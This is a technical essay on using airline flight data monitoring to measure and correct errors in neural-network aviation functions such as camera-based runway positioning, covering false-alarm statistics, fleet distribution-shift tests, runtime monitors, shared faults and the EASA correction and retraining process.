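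The recording has to be precise enough for the comparison. If the data frame gives latitude two 12-bit words to cover 360 degrees, each step is about 2.4 metres on the ground. With 20 bits, each step would be 38 metres, too coarse to reveal a 30-metre error. Timing mismatches affect sideways position less than distance along the path. For an aircraft flying at 138 knots, a half-second mismatch between the camera and the satellite receiver produces a 35-metre error along the path, but only a 1.5-metre sideways error if the aircraft is drifting at 3 metres per second.

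The reference must also be independent of the function. In the landing system that Klushyn and colleagues describe, software combines the camera's position estimate with data from other navigation sensors. If the recorded aircraft position includes the camera's estimate with a weight of 30%, a 30-metre error in that estimate shifts the recorded position by 9 metres and looks like a 21-metre error. Analysts should use the satellite receiver's own output as the reference instead.

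A shared runway database can cause a similar problem. A function that matches the corners in the image with their known coordinates needs survey data, and so does the satellite reference. If both use the same wrong coordinates, they may give the same wrong position. The localizer reading would probably differ from both for every aircraft that landed on that runway.

### How 600 frames multiply false alarms

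At ten images a second, the last minute of an approach contains 600 frames. Suppose the score exceeds its threshold on 1 frame in 1,000 even when nothing is wrong. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one exceedance during the approach would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^600 = 45%.

An airline with 1,000 approaches a day would have about 450 events to review. At 15 minutes each, that takes more than 110 hours.

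But frames a tenth of a second apart are far from independent. The same glare, cloud or dirt on the lens appears in one frame after another, so exceedances tend to come in runs. If an average run lasts 20 frames, the approach still has 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 exceeding frames on average, but only 0.6/20 = 0.03 runs. About 3% of approaches would then have an event, instead of 45%. In the extreme case, where every frame of an approach exceeds the threshold or none does, the share is 0.1%.

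A minimum duration has very different effects in these three cases. The table assumes that each run in the middle row has the same chance of ending at every frame.

| How exceedances occur | Any single frame | 3 frames in a row | 20 frames in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 45% | Less than 1 in a million | Practically never |
| In runs averaging 20 frames | 3.0% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Throughout the approach or not at all | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

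A minimum duration of three frames therefore removes random flicker but few of the events caused by glare. A longer minimum removes more glare events, but it also hides real errors that last less than two seconds, and the aircraft covers about 140 metres in that time.

A designer cannot predict the number of events from the share of test images above the threshold, since the same 0.1% share can produce anywhere from one event a day to 450. The tests need complete approaches, recorded frame by frame, and the designer should report how many of those approaches produced an event.

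### Testing a fleet for distribution shift

Conditions can change across a fleet without any single approach producing an event. An analyst can detect this by storing one number per approach, such as its median out-of-distribution score, and comparing the distribution of those numbers with the one assumed at approval.

Suppose the designer divides the approaches in the approval data into five bands by score, with 20% in each. If conditions in service are the same, 1,000 approaches should put about 200 in each band. Let O_j be the number observed in band j and E_j the number expected. The chi-squared statistic adds up the differences:

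χ² = Σ(O_j − E_j)²/E_j.

The monthly counts below are invented.

| Month | Lowest scores | Second band | Third band | Fourth band | Highest scores | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 195 | 203 | 192 | 204 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 190 | 188 | 197 | 206 | 219 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 171 | 180 | 193 | 214 | 242 | 16.25 |
| 4 | 150 | 166 | 190 | 222 | 272 | 47.1 |

With five bands, if nothing has changed, χ² exceeds 18.5 in about one month in 1,000. Month 4's value is far above that. Month 3 would have triggered an alarm at a threshold of 13.3, but that threshold would produce a false alarm in one month in 100.

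This calculation treats every approach as independent, but the same aircraft fly repeatedly to the same airports, so the scores from those approaches are alike. If this triples the variance of the counts, the analyst has to divide χ² by three, and the value for month 4 falls to 15.7, below the threshold. The designer can estimate this divisor from months when conditions were known to be stable.

In a very large fleet, the χ² test can flag shifts that are too small to matter. With 100,000 approaches and the same percentages as in month 1, χ² would be 75, although the largest difference in any band is less than one percentage point. The designer should therefore also set a minimum size for the shift. Half the sum of the absolute differences in shares gives the proportion of approaches that have changed band, which is 1.3% in month 1 and 9.4% in month 4.

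After an alarm, the analyst looks for a group of flights that accounts for it. Suppose that 10 of the fleet's 50 aircraft have a new type of camera lens, and that in month 4 they made 200 approaches, of which 110 (55%) fell in the highest band. The other 40 aircraft made 800 approaches, of which 162 (about 20%) fell in that band, as expected. The analyst would then have good reason to suspect the new lens.

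The test does not show whether the network has become less accurate. If tests before approval found poor estimates on 1% of approaches in each of the three lowest bands, 2% in the fourth and 5% in the highest, the expected overall rate of poor estimates rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. But those error rates may not hold for images from a new lens. To measure the network's accuracy on these images, analysts would have to compare the estimates from the ten aircraft with the reference position.

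### Experiments with monitors

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that they had not used to train their network. One monitor checked the ranges in the ODD, and another checked the four image properties. The third compared values from the last layer before the network's output with the values that layer had produced for correct detections.

The network was wrong on 20% of the images under a strict standard that required its box around the runway to closely overlap the true one. The percentages below follow from the published results.

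| Monitor | Wrong images flagged | Correct images flagged | Share of flagged images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD ranges | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The two input monitors did little better than chance at finding errors. If a fifth of the images had been flagged at random, about 20% of those would also have been errors. The monitor of internal values was clearly more selective. With all three monitors in use, the error rate among the images that passed was still about 18%. The paper concludes that present monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical systems.

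In an FDM program, a flagged image takes up an analyst's time rather than interrupting the crew's guidance, but when errors are rare, analysts spend more time reviewing images for each error they find. If the three monitors kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on 10,000 images of which only 100 were wrong, they would flag 48 wrong images and about 3,860 correct ones. An analyst would then find one error in roughly 80 flagged images.

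The researchers also degraded the images artificially. With light random noise, the property monitor flagged nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them. It also flagged every image with a medium-strength out-of-focus blur. But with simulated frosted glass at the same strength, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor flagged only about 16% of those errors. A camera window that slowly turned hazy might therefore produce few high-score events.

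The internal-value monitor flagged only 6% of the errors at the strongest noise level. It depends on the same network that the noise disrupts. The property monitor flagged all of the images at that noise level, so an airline that used both monitors would have some protection against the missed errors.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) breaks a runway network's internal representation down into 512 features, many of which respond to recognisable things such as runway edges and threshold markings. A monitor then checks whether enough of the useful features are present. With about 34 features, it reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked a random image with the runway above a random image without it 96% of the time.

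Detection and false-alarm rates depend on the threshold, so an AUROC of 0.96 does not determine either one. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal spread, it would correspond to detecting about 56% of the images without a runway at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 88% at 10%. The test was also fairly easy, because the images without a runway were landing pictures cropped so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. Images that contain a runway the network misplaces are harder to detect and matter more to airlines.

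These experiments used individual simulated or satellite-based images rather than complete flights, so none of them gives the number of events per approach.

### A confident error on an ordinary image

The runway's geometry provides a check that needs no outside reference. The four corners in an image give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. Software can find the position and attitude that fit the corners best, calculate where the corners should then appear, and measure the remaining differences r_i:

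T = Σ(r_i/σ_i)²,

where σ_i is the reported uncertainty of coordinate i. If the corners contain only the expected random errors, T should exceed 13.8 about once in 1,000 images.

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, tried this check on LARD, a public dataset of runway images. In the predictions for their validation images, they moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres to imitate a mistake their network had made. The altered predictions separated clearly from the normal ones because no aircraft position could account for all four corners. The paper does not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

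The check fails when the corners are wrong in a consistent way. If all four shift together as they would if the aircraft had moved, the software simply finds the wrong position, and T stays small. Navigation engineers call a large error that passes the system's own checks hazardous misleading information. Its probability is

P(|ŷ − y| > ℓ and √T < τ),

where y is the true position, ℓ is the alert limit and τ is the detection threshold.

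A network could realistically choose the wrong one of two parallel runways. About 64% of the images in the dataset used for the 2026 feature monitor came from airports with parallel runways, and the researchers had to paint a small coloured mark in a corner of the image to tell the network which runway to find. Suppose the aircraft is approaching the right runway and the network picks the left one, 300 metres from it. The image is within the ODD and looks ordinary. The network has found a real runway, so its confidence may be high and its estimates may not jump. If the runways have the same dimensions, the estimated corners also fit together.

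The satellite reference would show an error of 300 metres. The crew would probably notice it too and steer for the correct runway, which would produce an override event. If the error were only 20 metres, the pilots might correct it by eye without thinking, and the satellite reference could be the only evidence of it.

Routine comparison with a reference could also supply the fault rates missing from the safety calculation. Satellite operators have historical records of how often their signals fail, but Beyer Bruvik and colleagues found no comparable rates for networks that locate keypoints, so they assumed in their simulation that each corner is faulty once in 10,000 images. Airlines could replace that assumption with counts from real approaches. To show with 95% confidence that confident large errors occur on fewer than 1 in 100,000 approaches, a designer needs about 300,000 approaches without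 one. A fleet of 500 aircraft, each making four approaches a day, would complete that many in 150 days.

### Traffic without a transponder

A neural network could use camera images to warn pilots of nearby aircraft. Most airliners and many light aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that replies to signals from radars and other aircraft. If the aircraft with the camera records the replies from others, an analyst can list which of these aircraft were in the camera's view and count how many the network detected.

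Many gliders, balloons and small drones carry no transponder, so existing collision-avoidance systems cannot detect them. A camera would be most useful for these aircraft, but they are missing from the analyst's list. Ground radar may pick up some of them, though it often misses small, slow aircraft at low altitude, and airlines do not normally hold its data.

The saved images still allow a partial check. A reviewer can look at each reported object and decide whether it was a glider, a bird or a smudge on the lens, which gives the rate of false detections. Finding missed aircraft is much harder. If one image in 20,000 shows an aircraft without a transponder, a reviewer who looks at 1,000 random images a day will find one about every 20 days, and the network may have detected that one.

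Late detections are easier to find. If the network first detects a glider at 800 metres, the analyst can check any earlier images the aircraft saved to see whether the glider was already visible at 2 kilometres. At a closing speed of 80 metres per second, the delay would have left the crew 15 fewer seconds to react. This method cannot find a glider that the network never detected.

Analysts could estimate the miss rate for gliders from light aircraft that carry transponders and look about the same size in the image. If the network misses 10% of these aircraft, it might miss a similar share of gliders. But gliders are often white, with long thin wings, and may be harder to detect against cloud. The estimate would depend on the assumption that the network misses both at a similar rate, which analysts cannot test with routine flight data.

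### Speech recognition

A learned function might turn air traffic controllers' radio instructions into text for the crew. Its input events are fairly simple to define, because the aircraft can measure background noise, signal strength and the function's confidence, and record them as numbers without keeping any speech.

Someone normally has to listen to the audio to know whether the text was right. A small error rate per word can also be misleading. If the function gets 2% of words wrong, independently, a ten-word instruction contains at least one mistake 18% of the time, and that mistake could be a digit in an altitude.

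Listening again raises concerns about protecting crews, and they are stronger than with flight parameters. Pilots repeat the controller's instructions back over the radio, so the channel contains their voices. A cockpit microphone would also pick up private conversation. Airlines could limit the review to controllers' transmissions, or ask crews to volunteer a sample of flights. However, volunteers might speak more clearly than usual. If the function is meant to check that pilots repeat instructions correctly, controllers' transmissions alone would not show how it handles pilots' voices.

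Some instructions leave a trace in ordinary flight data. When a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude, a pilot normally sets that altitude on the autopilot panel, and many aircraft record the setting. An event could therefore occur when

A_text ≠ A_selected within 30 seconds of the instruction,

where A_text is the altitude in the function's text and A_selected is the one the pilot set. Analysts could count these differences without listening to anyone.

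A difference between the function's text and the crew's settings might mean that the text was wrong, that the pilot misheard, or that the crew had a reason to wait. Agreement does not prove the text correct, because a pilot who relied on it may have copied its mistake. The controller's record of the clearance would be a better reference where the control centre stores it and will share it. Neither record helps with instructions such as "expect a short delay", after which the crew might not change any setting.

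### Which functions have a reference

Analysts can obtain a post-flight reference when the function estimates something that another instrument measured, that a conventional program can recalculate, or that later events revealed. The table applies this to the functions above and to two others, runway overrun alerting and a neural collision-avoidance system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* applies its method to the collision-avoidance system, in which a network replaces a very large table of precalculated advice to save memory.

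| Function | Reference after the flight | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Runway position | Satellite position or landing beams, with surveyed coordinates | The function may share its runway database with the reference |
| Runway overrun alerting | The place where the aircraft stopped | An alert may make the crew brake harder and so prevent the overrun it predicted |
| Neural version of a collision-avoidance table | The original table, given the same inputs | This shows whether the network copied the table, not whether the table's advice was good |
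| Lamp identification | Maintenance records of the lamp installed | The records may be out of date |
| Detection of traffic with transponders | Recorded transponder replies | The other aircraft may report its position inaccurately |
| Detection of traffic without transponders | None for most missed aircraft | Reviewers can check only what the network detected or what appears in saved images |
| Speech recognition | Autopilot settings or controllers' records, for some instructions | Everything else requires listening |

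An airline can get a reference runway position for almost every approach at little extra cost, so it can measure the error directly and use the input events mainly to explain that error.

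## From a finding to a correction: who acts, and how quickly

An airline can discover that the runway-position function's estimates are poor in low sun by comparing them with satellite positions. The airline cannot retrain the network, because only the designer has the model and its training data. Aviation has one process for correcting how crews fly and another for correcting faulty designs, and a problem with a learned function involves both.

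### Two correction loops

EOFDM gives an example of how a finding can change what crews do. An airline noticed that more of its flights were exceeding its climb limit of 1,500 feet per minute when they were 1,000 feet below their level-off altitude. Staff from safety, operations and training studied the data and safety reports, interviewed crews and asked other airlines how they handled the problem. The airline then told the monitoring pilot to call out "2 to go" with 2,000 feet left, and tracked climb rates on later flights to see whether crews were slowing their climb in time.

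A design fault takes a different route. In the EU it comes under points 21.A.3A and 21.A.3B of Part 21, the rules on approving aircraft designs. This route can end in an airworthiness directive, a binding instruction to inspect, modify or restrict an aircraft. The right-hand column follows the steps EASA lists.

| Step | Problem with how crews fly | Fault in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The airline's analysts notice an event or a trend | The design approval holder collects and analyses data, 21.A.3A(a) |
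| Report | The safety manager informs the manager responsible for that part of the operation | The holder reports a potentially unsafe condition to the regulator, 21.A.3A(b) |
| Investigate | Airline specialists assess the risk | The holder investigates the condition, 21.A.3A(c) |
| Decide | The responsible manager accepts the risk, reduces it or stops the operation | The regulator determines whether the condition is unsafe, what operators must do and by when, 21.A.3B |
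| Act | The airline changes training or procedures | The regulator issues a directive and operators carry it out |
| Check | The airline measures the event rate again | EASA lists no separate step |

An airline can correct a problem in how its crews fly without anyone else's permission. An airworthiness directive generally takes longer, but it binds every operator of the affected design, including those that never noticed the fault.

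The missing check matters more for a network than for a worn part. A mechanic can confirm that a new part is in place, and engineers usually know why it is better. A new version of a network may still perform poorly in low sun, and only new measurements will show whether it does.

### What the airline and the designer each hold

A learned function falls between the two loops because neither company has everything it needs to correct a problem.

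| What a correction requires | Airline | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of ordinary approaches | Has them | Needs the airline to share them |
| The crew's explanation | Can ask through the gatekeeper | Depends on the airline |
| The model, its training data and its test results | Normally does not have them | Has them |
| Means to interpret the function's outputs | Needs the designer to supply them | Has them |
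| Control over crews' procedures | Yes | Can only recommend changes |
| Control over the model | No | Yes, subject to approval |

Airlines already share some findings with manufacturers. EOFDM describes an airline that introduced a new turboprop and found a few stall warnings in its flight data, each lasting less than a second. Most had occurred shortly after take-off in turbulence at one airport with unusual terrain. The airline sent the events to the manufacturer, and the aircraft's systems were found to have worked as designed. The manufacturer recommended a higher take-off speed, the airline added the conditions to its simulator training, and the events stopped within eight months. There had been only a few events, so calmer weather or chance may have helped.

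In another case, a crew reported that their aircraft had turned sharply to the right while slowing after landing. The airline's FDM team studied two months of landings and found many pilots using the hand control for nosewheel steering at well over 60 knots, against the manufacturer's advice. The safety department had not known that pilots were doing this. The steering system allows a larger wheel angle as the aircraft slows, so hard braking could make the wheel turn suddenly. The airline notified the manufacturer and changed its training.

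The steering problem arose from both the design and the pilots' habits, as problems with the runway-position function often would. The airline could work out the cause itself because the manual described how the steering limit varied with speed. No manual can describe a neural network's behaviour that simply, so the airline would need the designer's help much earlier. EOFDM reports no design change to the aircraft in either case, so these examples are better evidence for sharing data than for the claim that sharing leads to redesign.

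An FDM event may reveal a reportable occurrence under EU law, but is not one by itself. According to European Commission guidance quoted by EOFDM, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the potential reporter learns of the occurrence. If an analyst discovers a dangerous error three weeks after the flight, the report is due within 72 hours of the discovery, so slow processing also delays the report.

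### Ways of sharing the data

The simplest arrangement is for airlines to send the designer individual cases, as in the turboprop example. It costs little, but airlines may dismiss an isolated error. Suppose ten airlines each have 50 aircraft with the same function, each aircraft makes four approaches a day, and a serious error occurs once in 10,000 approaches. On average, the whole fleet has an error every five days, but each airline sees one only every 50. If airlines pass on 30% of the errors, the designer will wait about 50 days, rather than 15, to receive three cases.

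A contract can replace this with a routine supply of data from every approach. It would need to specify the data, the delivery time, who pays for storage and analysis, and what the designer sends back. The airline needs the designer's analysis to assess its own risk and needs to know when the model version changes. Ten airlines and six suppliers would need up to 60 such contracts, but only 16 agreements if they all joined one pooled program.

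EOFDM notes that some manufacturers also collect flight data directly, using on-board systems that are independent of the airline's FDM program. The manufacturer then doesn't have to wait for the airline to process its recordings, but it doesn't get the crew's account, and the agreement with the pilots has to cover data that bypasses the gatekeeper.

All these arrangements raise privacy problems. EOFDM says that raw flight data may be personal data under EU law, because someone could link them to a crew, and that the airline remains responsible for protecting them. It mentions fines of up to 4% of annual turnover. De-identified data avoid this problem but may leave the designer too little to investigate an error. Because the European Cockpit Association objects to commercial use, a contract would also have to separate safety analysis from product development.

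Pooled programs can find rare problems sooner. Airlines that contribute to STEADES, a program run by the airline association IATA, can also use the de-identified data for their own analysis and compare themselves with others. However, EOFDM warns that different FDM software may produce different results from the same event definition. A designer could reduce this problem by giving all airlines the same software to calculate the function's events. The pooled data would also have to include the model version and camera type, or analysts could miss a fault that affects only aircraft with a new lens.

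EASA expects its 2025 amendments to make FDM more useful for continuing airworthiness and for assessing new aircraft systems in service. It expects a "very limited" increase in manufacturers' costs, because they would give airlines slightly more help. That estimate is for ordinary FDM, and storing and reviewing camera images would cost considerably more.

### Shared faults

The main difference between monitoring crews and monitoring a learned function is that pilots differ and often make errors independently, while every aircraft with the same model has the same faults. Suppose 500 crews each make one approach in an evening, and each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging the runway's position. About five crews will misjudge it, and the number will almost never exceed 15. Now suppose a network fails on every aircraft on one evening in 100 and works perfectly on the other 99. The average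 is still five errors per evening, but all 500 happen on the same evening.

Real networks fall between these extremes because aircraft encounter different weather, runways and light. But if an airport repaints its runway markings and the network misreads the new pattern, most aircraft landing there that day could have the same error.

Shared faults also make duplication less useful. If two pilots each miss a problem 1% of the time, independently, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. Two copies of the same network given the same image fail together, so the second copy doesn't protect against an error in the model. EASA therefore expects designers who duplicate a function for reliability to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated.

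The contrast with pilots is only partial, since pilots learn from the same manuals and instructors, and many of those in the nosewheel example had the same bad habit. Conventional software also repeats its errors on every aircraft, and the design-fault loop exists partly to deal with such errors. The difference therefore weakens the comparison with crews more than the comparison with conventional systems.

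### Exposure before a correction

Because the fault is shared, any delay exposes the whole fleet. Under EASA's processing objective, an airline may let an aircraft make up to ten further flights before processing a recording. In a fleet of 500 aircraft, this allows

500 × 10 = 5,000 flights

before the first finding. At four flights a day, that takes two and a half days. A single pilot with a bad habit could make at most ten of those 5,000 flights.

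The exposure may be much larger, because an airline can choose a limit of 22 days instead. Each aircraft would make 88 flights in that time, and the fleet 44,000. Operators are often faster in practice. In EOFDM's 2023 survey of 46 operators, 80% took one to seven days from collecting the data to producing an analysis, and 15% took more than a week. The fleet would make 14,000 flights during a seven-day delay, in addition to any made before the airline collects the data.

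The reply is that a shared fault also produces evidence faster. An airline with one aircraft would wait almost seven years, on average, to see an error that occurs once in 10,000 approaches. A fleet of 500 sees one every five days. Suppose the designer needs k errors to recognise a fault, and a restriction takes effect D days after the last of them. With N aircraft making f approaches a day and a probability p of an error on each, the expected number of errors before the restriction is

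k + pNfD.

The table uses k = 3, p = 1 in 10,000, f = 4 and D = 60 days. EASA's limits for processing and validating data from offshore helicopters would account for 37 of those days.

| Aircraft | Days until the third error | Errors by then | Further errors during the delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 3 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 500 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 1.5 | 3 | 120 | 123 |

The reply is therefore right about detection, since the fault shows up sooner in a larger fleet, after the same number of errors. But errors during the delay increase with fleet size, so a processing time that is fast enough for correcting pilots' habits may be far too slow for a shared model. If the companies cut the delay from 60 days to ten, the total for 500 aircraft falls from 15 errors to five.

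A shared fault also needs only one correction. Airlines typically spread recurrent simulator training over three years, so a change taught only there could take that long to reach every pilot. If mechanics install a new model version on ten aircraft a day, they would finish a fleet of 500 in 50 days, but a mistake in the new version would also reach every aircraft.

### Why aircraft still need monitors on board

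FDM can protect later flights but not the one it analyses. An aircraft descending at 740 feet per minute touches down about 16 seconds after passing 200 feet. If the network gets the runway's position wrong at that point, even an analysis completed the same evening is too late to help that crew.

EASA therefore expects designers to provide ways to detect inputs outside the ODD during flight, and functions that keep the operation safe when such inputs occur. For the runway-position function, a monitor could withdraw the validity flag and alert the crew, who would then land by eye or go around. With the figures above, the crews of 500 aircraft would encounter 15 errors before the restriction took effect. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues combined missed 52% of the wrong images. At that rate, crews would get no warning of about eight of the 15 errors.

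Post-flight analysis can measure m by comparing the estimates with satellite positions, and the designer can use the result to improve the monitor. It can also reveal changes across the fleet that no single aircraft could detect. An airline therefore needs both post-flight and on-board monitoring, and a designer would still have to provide the on-board monitoring even if the airline had a good FDM program.

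### Restricting the function or switching it off

The airline and the designer can reduce the risk before they understand the cause. For example, they can remove low sun from the operational design domain (ODD) if the errors occur mainly in those conditions. In its guidance on initial safety assessment, EASA suggests identifying the parts of the ODD where errors are concentrated and considering limitations there. Engineers can repeat that analysis with in-service data.

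Take the earlier example, with poor estimates on 1% of approaches in high sun and 5% in low sun. For every 10,000 approaches, the restriction has these effects:

| Share of approaches in low sun | Poor estimates before | Poor estimates after | Approaches without the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 140 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 260 | 60 | 4,000 |

Within days, an airline could tell its crews not to use the function in low sun. The regulator could make the restriction binding on every operator through an airworthiness directive. Software that disabled the function automatically would be more reliable than an instruction, but as a design change it would need its own approval.

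Crews must also be able to recognise the restricted condition. An airline can calculate the sun's position for each planned arrival, but a pilot may not notice that the camera window has become slightly hazy. The airline can use FDM to check compliance by counting low-sun approaches where the function was left on.

If nobody can identify the conditions that produce the errors, switching the function off may be the only safe choice. What is lost depends on what the function does. Without the runway-position display, pilots in good visibility can land as they did before. Switching off a camera that detects traffic removes useful warnings as well as false ones. If the camera gives a useful warning once in 20,000 flights and causes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 100,000, switching it off loses five useful warnings for each dangerous manoeuvre prevented.

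### Retraining and renewed approval

The network cannot correct itself in the meantime. Under the proposal that EASA described to Halldale, the designer would have to retrain it offline. This slows corrections, but it keeps the version in service identical to the approved one. If each aircraft learned from its own flights, a fleet of 500 aircraft would soon contain 500 different models, and evidence from one would be of little use in assessing the others.

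Before retraining, the designer has to find out whether more data can solve the problem. EASA distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. If the network saw too few low-sun images in training, adding more should help. If glare makes the runway indistinguishable from noise, more such images will not restore the missing detail. The designer might then need a different camera or a permanently narrower ODD.

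The designer then collects and labels new images, retrains the network and tests it. The designer has to reserve some of the new images for testing and repeat the old tests, since retraining can change the network's behaviour in conditions that had caused no trouble.

Suppose retraining cuts the rate of poor estimates in low sun from 5% to 2% but raises it in high sun from 1% to 1.5%. For an airline with 10% of its approaches in low sun, the overall rate rises from 1.4% to 1.55%. For one with 40%, it falls from 2.6% to 1.7%. Because the same update can help one airline and hurt another, the designer and the regulator need to know how each airline uses the function.

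EASA's concept paper allows designers to reuse some evidence when they change an approved model or its use. For example, when a function approved at one airport has to work at another, the designer collects and checks new data and verifies the trained model again, but can keep some earlier work on requirements and model design. Retraining for low sun is probably closest to this case. The objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording apply again to every kind of change that EASA lists. EASA also expects designers to keep the training, validation and test data under version control, so engineers can trace changes between versions.

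After approval, the designer could install the new version on 25 aircraft first. Together, these aircraft would make 100 approaches a day, about ten of them in low sun, so 1,000 low-sun approaches would take 100 days. If the rate of poor estimates had fallen from 5% to 2%, the designer would expect about 20 poor estimates instead of 50, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With only 100 low-sun approaches, the designer would expect two instead of five, a difference that chance could easily explain.

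The restriction can stay in force during this trial if the network processes images in low sun without displaying its estimates to the crew. Analysts can then compare the recorded estimates with satellite positions and recommend lifting the restriction once the improvement is clear.
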